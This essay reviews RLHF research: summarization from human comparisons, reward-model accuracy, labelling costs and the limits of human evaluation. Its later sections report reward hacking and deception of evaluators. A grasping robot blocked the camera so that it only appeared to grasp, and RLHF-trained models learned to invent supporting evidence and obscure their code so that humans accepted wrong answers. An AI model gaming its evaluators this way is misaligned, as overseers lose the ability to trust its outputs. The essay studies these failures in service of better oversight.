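The researchers trained only on Reddit posts, because simply copying sentences from a news article already summarizes it well. They started with a collection of about 3 million posts and removed duplicates, posts on certain sensitive topics and posts from forums that most people would find hard to follow. They also required the human-written summary to have between 24 and 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts. About two thirds of these were about relationships. The goal was to write the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens.

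The new policies didn't become copiers. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by the share of a summary's word pairs that appear in the same order in the post. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, this share was 49% for the supervised baseline and 46% after training on comparisons. For the smaller models, it rose from 49% to 53%.

These results can't show which change prevented the copying, because the models, labels, data and starting point all changed at once. The starting point probably mattered a lot, since starting from a supervised baseline had already reduced copying in 2019. But the policy trained that way was inaccurate and unpopular with labelers, so something else must have improved too.

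### Better summaries than the Reddit users wrote

In 61% of comparisons, labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the Reddit users' own. The figure for the largest supervised baseline, with 13 billion parameters, was 43%. Training on comparisons therefore improved the summaries more than making the model ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries were preferred about 70% of the time.

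The baseline's 43% is unsurprising. It learned to imitate the Reddit users' summaries, including the bad ones, so it was unlikely to beat them consistently. Comparisons can teach a policy to avoid writing bad summaries.

In a separate evaluation, labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The policies trained on comparisons beat the supervised baselines on all four, most clearly on coverage. The larger policy's summaries received a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised baseline of the same size and 23% for the summaries written by Reddit users.

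One post shows what better coverage looks like. A nervous 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date, which will begin with a half-hour cycle ride to the beach. The supervised baseline mentions the date and the beach and asks what to bring. The policy trained on comparisons also mentions the cycling, the nerves and that this is the writer's first ever date. (The researchers chose this example because it was short, so it may not be typical.)

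### How much was just length

A longer summary can cover more, and the trained policies wrote summaries close to the 48-token limit. Labelers might therefore have preferred them mainly for their length. To test this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons. In effect, it assumes that

log odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + c × log(length of A / length of B)

where s_A and s_B measure how good the two sources of summaries are, and c measures how much labelers favour length. If both summaries are equally long, the last term is zero, and the remaining difference gives the preference that length can't explain.

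Adjusting for length lowered labelers' preference for the larger policy's summaries over the Reddit users' by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of the larger policy's advantage over the supervised baseline of the same size. The adjustment assumes that extra length helps every source equally, which may not be true. However, the policy also beat the baseline within each range of summary lengths, so length can't be the whole explanation.

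Whether the adjustment is fair to the policy is debatable. Within a fixed limit, using the space to include another important point is part of writing a good summary. But a Reddit user writing one line for other users had no reason to fill 48 tokens.

The same objection applies more generally. The policy learned from people trained on the researchers' criteria, and labelers using those criteria then judged it, but the Reddit users had never seen the criteria. On these evaluations, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another, so the 2019 mismatch between labelers and researchers didn't recur. The results show that the policy was better than the Reddit users at meeting the researchers' definition of a good summary, but not that it could beat a skilled writer given the same instructions.

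### From Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues also had their Reddit policies summarize CNN/Daily Mail articles without further training. Labelers rated the results from 1 to 7. All the models in the table have 6.7 billion parameters except T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from outside the study.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
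| Supervised baseline trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Pretrained model, shown some examples | 142 | 4.60 |
| Policy trained on Reddit comparisons | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised baseline trained on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, trained on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The policy nearly matched a model of the same size that had trained on news summaries, even though its summaries were much shorter. The supervised baseline, which was trained to imitate Reddit users, did slightly worse on news than the pretrained model. It seems that training on comparisons improved summarizing in a way that also applies to news articles, and that the baseline learned more about how Reddit users write.

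The policy's summaries are nearly as good as the human-written highlights, as the researchers say, but the score for the first three sentences shows that those highlights set a low standard. The difference between the policy and the supervised Reddit baseline is better evidence of transfer.

Stiennon and colleagues also suggest that the policy would have scored higher if it had written longer summaries. Among the policy's summaries, scores rose by 0.87 points for each additional 100 characters. Extending this trend to 300 characters would give a score of about 6.3, higher than any in the table. But the policy's summaries rarely came close to that length, so the trend is weak evidence of how good such long summaries would be.

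### What the reward models had learned

A reward model could predict many human choices without relying much on meaning. To test for this, the researchers gave the reward models pairs in which one text should clearly be better. The table shows how often each model scored the better text higher.

| Better text | Worse text | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles swapped | 93% | 97% |
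| Title of the post | Title of another post from the same forum | 99% | 97% |
| First three sentences in order | Same sentences shuffled | 68% | 76% |
| Title of the post | Same title written twice | 85% | 58% |
| Human-written summary of an embarrassing story | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34% | 75% |

Both reward models almost always gave a summary a lower score when it reversed who did what to whom. A measure that only counts shared words would have trouble detecting the reversal, because the words stay nearly the same. The smaller model favoured summaries with an irrelevant request for advice, and the larger model did not. But the larger model was much worse at rejecting a repeated title, so making a reward model larger doesn't improve it in every respect.

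In a subtler test, labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries. Other people, who didn't know which version had been edited, preferred the edited one 86% of the time. The larger reward model scored it higher 84% of the time, and the smaller model 81%.

The reward models were biased towards longer summaries, which is not visible in these averages. The larger model matched people on edits that lengthened a summary, preferring 89% of them, but it preferred only 66% of edits that shortened one, ten percentage points below people. The averages imply that about three quarters of the edits added length, so the model appears closer to people than it would if there were equal numbers of lengthening and shortening edits.

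The reward model also made mistakes on individual edits. One summary said that a friend had smashed the writer's phone and "now I lost a good friend". A labeler changed the last word to "phone", but the reward model lowered the score by 0.64. Under the model's formula, that difference gives the improved version about a 35% chance of winning a comparison. Another edit corrected "doesn't like me and I don't like her" to say that the writer still liked her, and the score rose by 0.64.

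On real comparisons, the larger reward model agreed with labelers about as often as labelers agreed with each other. When comparing two summaries written by the trained policy, it agreed with a labeler 62% of the time, and two labelers agreed 60% of the time. On news summaries, which it had never trained on, the figures were 66.5% and 66.9%. This is good for a reward model, but it doesn't prevent over-optimization.

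### Repeating the Reddit experiment

OpenAI released its comparisons, so other groups could repeat the experiment without hiring labelers. The most thorough reproduction is by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They trained the openly available Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, four times each.

Reward models, policies and win rates all improved with model size, as in 2020. GPT-3.5, the judge, chose the best large policy's summary over the Reddit user's nearly 80% of the time. The policies of the two larger sizes also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's labelers had never compared summaries by Pythia models, so this suggests that comparisons collected for one family of models can be used to train another.

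The 80% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figures, because a language model judged the summaries. The policies beat supervised baselines at every summary length, but their win rate also rose with length. Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether longer summaries were better or GPT-3.5 just preferred them.

Training was less reliable for the smallest models. Two of the four runs over-optimized, ending about 50 and 85 nats from their supervised baselines. Both policies received high rewards, but their summaries beat the Reddit users' summaries less than 20% of the time. Some ran whole sentences together without spaces.

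The smallest reward models may have been part of the problem. On pairs where GPT-3.5 also made a choice, they agreed with it only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The larger reward models agreed with it 73% and 77% of the time. Accuracy against the human labels also varied a lot between batches of comparisons, from 51% to 77% for the smallest models.

Stiennon and colleagues reported no such collapse in their main small policy, which was only slightly larger. They tried at least seven learning rates for each reward model, trained three to ten versions and kept the best. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and reported every run, including the failures, so their results are probably a better guide to what a single attempt with a small model will produce.

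They also used the comparisons to train models with DPO, which needs no separate reward model. At all three sizes, DPO's implied scores predicted labelers' choices on held-out pairs less accurately than an ordinary reward model did. The researchers suspect this is because a reward model can change its score easily through its final layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to get the same effect.

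Huang and colleagues compared each token of a trained model's summary with the pretrained model's top prediction at that point to see what training had changed. Most tokens matched. The main differences came at the beginning of the summary and at the end, where the trained models had learned to stop. This fits the idea that most of the ability to summarize comes from pretraining, though a few different words at the start can change what the rest of a summary is about.

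A smaller reproduction used CarperAI's trlX software and GPT-J, another openly available model. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* reports that the predicted reward rose during training while ROUGE fell below the supervised model's score. Stiennon and colleagues had also found slightly lower ROUGE scores after training on comparisons. The reproduction had no human judgements, so it can't show whether the summaries improved. One would expect ROUGE to fall if the policy had learned to write better summaries than the Reddit users, but also if it had started to exploit its reward model.

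Researchers still use the Reddit data to test new training methods. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) includes three methods that train models on choices made by language models instead of people, and the resulting summaries beat the Reddit users' 76 to 78% of the time. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses the same 123,169 filtered posts. The Reddit users' summaries are now fairly easy to beat, so comparing two new methods directly would probably be more informative than comparing each with those summaries.

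## How many labels were needed, and how to count them

Training took 700 comparisons for a simulated robot, 5,000 for a writing style, 5,500 for an Atari game and about 65,000 for Reddit summaries. Summarizing therefore needed more than 90 times as many labels as the robot task. But a labeler can compare two clips in a few seconds, while comparing two summaries takes minutes, so the number of labels is a poor measure of effort. The gap between the tasks looks quite different when measured by the share of the policy's behaviour that people saw, the information in their answers, or the hours and money spent.

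### The share of behaviour that people saw

The table compares what people saw with what a policy produced in one training run. The counts come from the papers, and the percentages are calculated from those counts, not published results.

| Task | Comparisons | People saw at most | One training run | Share | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot backflip, 2017 | 900 | 45 minutes | 70 hours | 1.1% | Under 1 hour |
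| Atari, 2017 | 5,500 | 275,000 steps | 50 million steps | 0.55% | About 5 hours |
| Atari, 2018 | 6,800 | 340,000 steps | 50 million steps | 0.68% | About 9 hours |
| Style, 2019 | 5,000 | 20,000 texts | 2 million texts | 1% | Not given |
| Summaries, 2019 | 60,000 | 240,000 texts | 2 million texts | 12% | Not given |
| Summaries, 2020 | 65,000 | 130,000 texts | 1 million texts | 13% | Thousands of hours |

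Christiano and colleagues give the share of steps labeled in 2017 as less than 1% in the abstract of the published paper, but as about 0.1% in the abstract on the conference's website. The Atari runs support the first figure. Each comparison shows two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of a run. At 0.1%, labelers could have made only 1,000 comparisons.

In the robot tasks, 700 comparisons cover 35 minutes of movement. The lower figure might fit these tasks, but only if a run lasted about 580 hours of simulated time, and the backflip run lasted about 70 hours.

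Even "less than 1%" doesn't quite hold for the behaviours without a score. The backflip labels covered slightly over 1% of the robot's practice. The agent that kept level with other cars in Enduro trained for 4 million frames, and its 1,300 comparisons covered up to 1.6% of them. If the 4 million are screen frames, four of which make up one agent step, the share was up to 6.5%.

The percentages for text are less certain. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had 5% of the questions answered by five labelers each, and they counted every answer as a label. At that rate, 60,000 labels cover only about 50,000 questions and 200,000 summaries, which lowers the share from 12% to 10%.

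For the main style policies, people compared only texts by the original language model. They saw none of the 2 million texts that a policy wrote during training, so the 1% is a ratio between two separate sets of texts. Likewise, none of the labelled summaries that Stiennon and colleagues list came from the final summarization policies of 2020. Several training runs also shared one reward model. For example, three small policies were trained against the third-round model, and dividing its labels by the texts from all three runs would give a much lower share than dividing them by the texts from one run.

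The share also depends on how long training lasts. Training twice as long on the same labels would halve it, although people would have done the same work. The share is useful for showing that people can't watch everything an agent does, but not for deciding which task was harder to teach.

### How much information an answer carries

OpenAI described the backflip as needing "900 bits of feedback", while DeepMind (2017) called the same answers 900 "pieces of feedback". The second description is safer. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options when the answer is always right. The 2017 reward model assumed that labelers get about 5% of even the most obvious pairs wrong, and with that error rate a two-way answer carries at most

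1 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.71 bits

At 0.71 bits each, 900 answers carry about 640 bits. If labelers make mistakes 10% of the time, the top of the range that Ibarz and colleagues measured on Atari, the limit falls to 0.53 bits per answer and about 480 in total. (A "tie" is a third possible answer, which raises these limits somewhat.)

Most answers carry less than the one-bit limit because the reward model can often predict them. If the model already gives clip 1 a 90% chance of being chosen, and 5% of answers are mistakes, the answer provides only about 0.18 bits on average. For two-way answers, 900 bits is therefore an upper bound on the information the robot's teachers conveyed.

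Labelers' agreement rates allow a rough estimate of how much information each answer about summaries carried. If every pair has a better summary and each labeler independently picks it 83% of the time, two labelers agree 72% of the time, as they did in the 2020 training data, and one answer carries at most about a third of a bit. In 2019, labelers chose among four summaries and agreed 46% of the time on Reddit posts. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the other three summaries, they picked the best one about 65% of the time, and each answer carried about half a bit.

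By this estimate, the 60,000 answers from 2019 and the 65,000 from 2020 contained about the same amount of information, less than four kilobytes each. Yet the policy trained on the 2019 answers copied sentences, while the one trained on the 2020 answers wrote better summaries than the Reddit users. The number of bits measures how consistently labelers answered, whatever they were judging. If many labelers check only whether a summary copies the post, their answers can contain a lot of information about copying but be nearly useless for teaching a model to summarize.

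### Hours and money

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Training took a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor, which cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as labelling. By their figures, even free labels would have reduced the total cost of $61 by only about 60%.

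The labour estimate is probably a little low. At three to five seconds per answer, 5,500 comparisons take between 4.6 and 7.6 hours. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, they take 7.3 hours and cost $53. These figures exclude the time contractors spent learning the game and the time researchers spent writing instructions and supervising the contractors.

Ziegler and colleagues' label counts exclude the test questions and discarded answers involved in finding good labelers. They report that this extra work could easily exceed the labelling itself in a short training run, though it was modest in the longer ones. Their count of 5,000 labels for a writing style therefore probably understates the work more than their count of 60,000 for summaries. The extra work per task falls if the same labelers go on to other tasks.

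In 2020, the training comparisons took thousands of labeler hours and a lot of researcher time. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, each comparison took nearly two minutes or more on average, including reading and note-taking, while comparing a pair of clips took three to five seconds.

Training the larger policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, compared with one GPU-day for an Atari agent. From 2017 to 2020, the number of comparisons grew about 12-fold, labelling time at least 400-fold and GPU time about 320-fold. Labour and computing grew by similar factors, so the 2017 argument that labels were not the only important cost still applied. However, the GPUs were different, and the 320 GPU-days exclude pretraining.

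The labels can also be useful beyond the policy they were collected to train. Comparisons collected for one Atari game are of little use for another, while the 2020 comparisons trained several reward models at OpenAI and, after their release, models at other organizations. Counting all these uses would make the labelling time per use much lower.

### What more labels bought

For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues found similar performance with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels. Labelers preferred the policy trained on 20,000 labels to the one trained on 5,000 only 52% of the time for happiness and 53% for description. Even 2,500 labels gave good results for happiness. The description policy did poorly with that number, which the researchers attributed to chance in training.

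The results for summaries were erratic. The table compares the policy trained on 60,000 labels with policies trained on fewer.

| Labels for the other policy | 60,000-label policy preferred, Reddit | 60,000-label policy preferred, news | Other policy's ROUGE, Reddit | Other policy's ROUGE, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 79% | 47% | 10.1 | 29.6 |
| 30,000 | 40% | 62% | 11.0 | 27.0 |

The 60,000-label policies had ROUGE scores of 11.2 on Reddit and 28.7 on news. Ziegler and colleagues write that ROUGE improved significantly with more labels on both datasets, but their numbers support this only for Reddit. On news, the policy trained on the fewest labels had the highest score, and labelers slightly preferred it too. Because there was only one training run for each amount, these results can't show whether labels beyond 15,000 helped with news.

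Adding labels also had uneven effects on Atari scores. Without demonstrations, doubling the synthetic labels from 3,400 to 6,800 raised the average score in Breakout from 40 to 100, with smaller gains in Enduro and Seaquest. Pong scores did not change, while scores fell from 4,000 to 3,000 in BeamRider and from 7,800 to 5,800 in Q\*bert. In the 2017 system, by contrast, going from 3,300 to 5,500 labels raised the Q\*bert score from 5,000 to 13,000.

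Some of this noise comes from training the policy, so the effect of more labels is easier to measure in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out answers by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

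At that rate, each further point of accuracy requires 1.9 times as many comparisons. From a base of 65,000, one more point takes about 122,000 comparisons in total, two take 229,000 and three take 430,000. Three points would need at least 13,000 hours of labelling at the 2020 pace. Doubling the size of the reward model raises accuracy about as much as tripling the number of labels. A model about three times larger, with some 21 billion parameters instead of 6.7 billion, should gain the same three points from the existing labels.

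The trend can't continue forever, because a reward model can't predict a labeler's random mistakes. If we roughly assume that labelers pick the better summary 83% of the time, a perfect reward model would match a single labeler's answer 83% of the time, while another labeler would match it only 72% of the time. Reward models therefore have some room to improve beyond human agreement, but each additional percentage point would take nearly twice as many labels as the one before.

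Whether a point of accuracy is worth the money depends on how much it improves the policy, and accuracy on ordinary pairs is an imperfect guide to how well a reward model works when a policy is optimized against it. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons reduced over-optimization in their simulated setting. The extra labels may therefore be worth more than the small gain in accuracy suggests, particularly if they cover the kinds of text that a policy produces late in training.

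### What pretraining and practice supplied

A policy learns more than a few thousand comparisons can contain. The Atari agents learned to steer and shoot from 50 million steps of play, and the comparisons only had to show which results were good. The task was still demanding for 5,500 labels, because the reward model also had to learn from them what submarines and paddles look like.

The style policies needed almost the same number of labels, but their job was much narrower because GPT-2 could already write cheerful sentences and probably tell them from gloomy ones. This is a good reason not to treat 5,000 as the number of labels needed to teach a model something new.

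The summarization models of 2020 had even more help. They were pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens, and the supervised baselines then learned from roughly 117,000 posts with summaries written by Reddit users. These summaries don't count as labels, and the researchers didn't have to pay for them, but each one contains far more information than a choice between two texts. A project without existing examples would have to pay for some, or start from a model that doesn't yet do the task well.

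Reinforcement learning didn't need the human-written summaries, so Stiennon and colleagues could use a larger set of about 270,000 posts for it. The reward model, trained on 65,000 comparisons, scored a million summaries, including summaries of posts that no labeler had read.

The accuracy figures give some idea of how much pretrained models contributed. Increasing model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters takes a little over six doublings, which add about 11 points of accuracy at the average rate. Increasing the number of comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000 takes three doublings, which add about 3 points. Over the ranges tested, larger models therefore improved accuracy more than three times as much as additional labels did. Not all of the 11 points come from pretraining, because larger models also have more capacity. But label counts from 2020 are hard to interpret without knowing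 the size of the model that used them.

### Fewer labels for robots

Later robot methods needed fewer labels mostly because they made better use of the agent's own experience. PEBBLE, for example, taught a backflip with 50 human comparisons instead of 900. If each answer picked one of two options and 5% were wrong, the 50 answers would convey at most 36 bits in total, about the information in seven random letters. The 18-fold reduction comes from a single behaviour, so it may not carry over to other tasks.

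SURF, a method from 2022, also trains on pairs of clips that nobody has compared. The reward model labels some of these pairs when it can predict the answer with high confidence, though a confident mistake then becomes training data. SURF also crops clips to different start and end points, which produces several training examples from each human answer.

Few-shot preference learning, also from 2022, first trains the reward model on comparisons from a family of related tasks, then adapts it to a new task with a small number of labels. As in pretraining a language model, most of the learning happens before anyone labels the new task. That small number doesn't include the labels for the earlier tasks, so the method saves the most work when those tasks have known rewards and a program can label their comparisons.

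### Simulated labelers and a tenfold saving

The largest reported reduction in labels for language models comes from a system that updates continuously. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on 200,000 varied prompts, including writing, coding and mathematics. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a policy trained on 200,000 choices between the original model's answers.

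For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers. The reward model has 100 small networks attached to one shared language model, and the program requests a comparison of the two answers on which their predictions vary most. This is the 2017 disagreement rule, with 100 networks instead of three. In one example, the answers described the sentiment of a comment. The least useful pair to compare was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral".

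After every 64 choices, the program updates the reward model and the policy. The policy's training signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats another answer, minus one half, so an answer with a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of 0.2. Earlier online systems of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every signal.

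The tenfold saving comes from two changes, training online and selecting which questions to ask. It is measured against a system that collects all its choices from the original model, an approach that had already worked badly on Atari in 2017. Online training with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than this baseline, so question selection accounts for only part of the saving. Asghari and colleagues put the gains of earlier active methods at two to five times, and Oh and colleagues, testing a different rule, found no consistent gain over random selection.

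This experiment also used simulated choices instead of human ones. They came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. This reward model converted its scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, on which the student reward models were also based, and it graded the finished policies too. This is a reasonable way to compare methods without collecting new human labels, but the saving in labels could be smaller with real labelers, because their standards shift and they don't follow the formula exactly.

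Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their method would match a billion with the older one, a thousandfold reduction. They fitted a curve to each method's win rates and extended both, taking the older method's curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 choices they tested. Unlike the tenfold figure, which they measured, the thousandfold figure depends almost entirely on the shape of the curves.

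Theoretical work also addresses how many labels a problem needs. Earlier guarantees for methods that choose which pairs to label mostly cover the worst case. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a method whose guarantee depends on the difficulty of the particular problem, so easier problems need fewer labels. This fits the early results, in which training a model to write in a given style and training it to summarize needed very different numbers of labels.

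### Millions of pairs and a few human answers

Some newer datasets are far larger than those of the early studies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a collection of 40 million pairs and uses 26 million of them, 400 times as many as OpenAI used in 2020, to train eight reward models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. The models achieved the best results at the time on seven benchmarks.

People verified only some of the labels on the 26 million pairs, and language models used this human guidance to select and label the rest. In 2020, the number of pairs a reward model trained on was nearly the same as the number of human answers, but this is no longer true. Tests of parts of the procedure also showed that careful selection contributed to the results, so the size of the dataset alone doesn't explain them.

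*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to decide which pairs people should label. A general-purpose model first labels every pair, following written principles and a few examples. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. A label is probably right if the scores strongly support it, and the program reverses it without human review if they strongly contradict it. People label pairs from the uncertain range in between, starting near the reversed pairs. The reward model then trains again on their labels and the machine labels most likely to be right.

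In tests on OpenAI's Reddit summaries and a collection of conversations with AI assistants, the labels after several rounds were about as accurate as a full set of human labels, with only 6 to 7% of the human labelling. For the 65,000 comparisons from 2020, that share would be about 4,000 to 4,500 human answers. Policies trained on these labels did better than policies trained on the fully human ones, perhaps because the procedure removed some careless answers.

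The method works only if the general-purpose model roughly understands the task, so Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of less than 0.1% of the pairs before relying on it. Such models have usually already learned from large amounts of human feedback, which is not included in the 6 to 7%. That figure is also a share of the labels, not of the time spent on them. Labelling time is likely to fall by less than the number of labels, because the program leaves the easy pairs to the language model and sends people the difficult ones, which probably take longer to judge.

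## What the experiments did not test, and what later studies found

Labeling took little time in the four studies partly because people could judge every task from a short clip or a short text. Christiano and colleagues didn't claim to have gone beyond such tasks. They acknowledged a large earlier literature on learning from preferences, and claimed to provide the first evidence that the approach could scale economically to the best reinforcement learning systems of the time.

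Choosing tasks with a known score also made sense, because nobody could have measured the method's success from videos of backflips alone.

Anyone who wants to use the method more widely, however, has to rely on several assumptions that the studies left untested:

- People can tell which of two behaviours is better by looking at them.
- Comparing is a better use of people's time than demonstrating the task or writing a reward by hand.
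- The number of comparisons stays affordable as tasks get harder.
- The people who grade the finished policy would notice if it had learned the wrong thing.
- People mostly want the same thing, so their disagreements are mostly mistakes.

### The robot that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's grasping robot is an early case where the first assumption failed. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, and people watching mistook this for grasping. More comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the behaviour. In over-optimization, by contrast, the policy finds behaviour that the reward model scores highly but people would reject if they saw it.

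In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged more generally that the algorithm can perform only as well as the evaluator's sense of which behaviours look correct. Adding lines to the picture solved the problem for this robot, but somebody first had to notice that it was holding nothing. Such a failure is fairly easy to notice in a simulator, where the program tracks the position of every object, but much harder to notice in a summary of a book that the labeler hasn't read.

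Stiennon and colleagues described the mistakes of summarization models as fairly low-risk and easy to spot, but thought that more capable systems would probably make subtler and more dangerous ones. One remedy they suggested was to train models that help people judge outputs.

### Summarizing whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a version of this at OpenAI. If a labeler had to read a whole novel before judging a summary of it, each label would cost more than 50 times as much. The researchers therefore split the task:

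1. A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarizes each one.
2. The program joins the summaries of about 10 to 13 passages, and the model summarizes the result.
3. This repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

The model also received earlier summaries from the same level as context. Labelers wrote and compared summaries at each level, but they checked each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of the model's own summaries. The training otherwise followed the 2020 study closely, using versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

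The researchers tested the models on Goodreads' 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too new to be in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the models' from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. On average, its summaries were still much worse than the human ones. The larger model did clearly better after training on comparisons than after imitation alone, and the smaller one improved less.

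Splitting the task made the labels affordable, but it also hid some mistakes from the labelers. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The model was given only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. A labeler who read only that passage might well have accepted the summary. Wu and colleagues also point to mysteries, where a detail becomes important only much later, and to love or resentment that builds up through moments too small to be included in any chapter summary.

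The full summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes from each level carried over to the next. They also often read like lists of events. Training at the upper levels should have helped with this, but models trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as models trained on the whole tree. The last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

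### More convincing but not more correct

A book summary can be wrong because neither the model nor the labeler has seen enough. A model might also learn to make wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this on two tasks with known answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, now the usual name for the method.)

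In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on test cases of their own. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Evaluators were paid more for correct decisions.

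The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The table shows what changed after reinforcement learning. The last column counts only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

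| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

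The evaluators' comments help explain how this happened. The question-answering models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Its programs could pass the evaluators' own tests and still be partly wrong.

The time limit probably explains some of the effect on questions. A typical passage had about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The 2020 labelers, by contrast, had short posts and enough time to read them.

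The programming result has a different weakness, because the reward came from a program rather than from people. The researchers chose this reward to resemble the checks made by evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The verdicts correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49. A reward model trained on the verdicts would therefore probably have learned a similar reward.

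The tasks were difficult for all the models, which had about 7 billion parameters. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its approval only by being more persuasive, while a stronger model could also raise it by answering correctly. The experiment therefore can't show how large the effect is in stronger models.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues warned that somebody could deliberately use human feedback to make a model more persuasive. Wen and colleagues got this result by accident, with ordinary training methods. They tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The probe had been almost perfect at recognizing flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did no better than chance on their own models.

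### Models as judges

When people can't judge a task well, capable models might help. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested models on judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a task that even experts find hard. A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed.

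The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models had scores that guessing could have produced. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

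The comparison somewhat favours the researchers. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader asked whether the researchers, unlike the models, had been able to discuss and revise their judgements. The researchers did discuss the proposals in pairs before giving their final scores, and the 77% comes from these revised scores. The models did better when the two proposals answered different research questions, with Fable 5 choosing correctly in 69% of 74 such pairs. When both proposals answered the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

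Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with researchers, not whether the chosen project would have worked better. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

AI does much better at safety research when progress is easy to measure. In another 2026 project from Anthropic, AI agents developed methods for reducing ten well-defined failures in language models, with benchmarks to score each attempt. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The 2017 robot and Atari tasks also had automatic scores. Learning from human judgement is most useful where no such score exists, and models can't yet replace the human judges on at least one task of this kind.

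### Demonstrations for the same money

The early studies tested learning from comparisons against several alternatives, but never gave people the same number of hours to spend on each. The closest they came to such a test with hand-written rewards was OpenAI's backflip formula, which was a single attempt. The robot benchmarks also came with hand-written rewards, but Christiano and colleagues didn't count the hours spent writing them.

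The gap matters most for the 2020 summaries, because the policy learned from comparisons by carefully trained labelers, while the supervised baseline imitated summaries that Reddit users had written for their own purposes. The policy's advantage could therefore come from the method, from better human data, or from both. To separate the effects of method and data, the same labelers would have had to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries for a model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and called collecting those summaries "prohibitively expensive", since the comparisons alone had taken thousands of hours.

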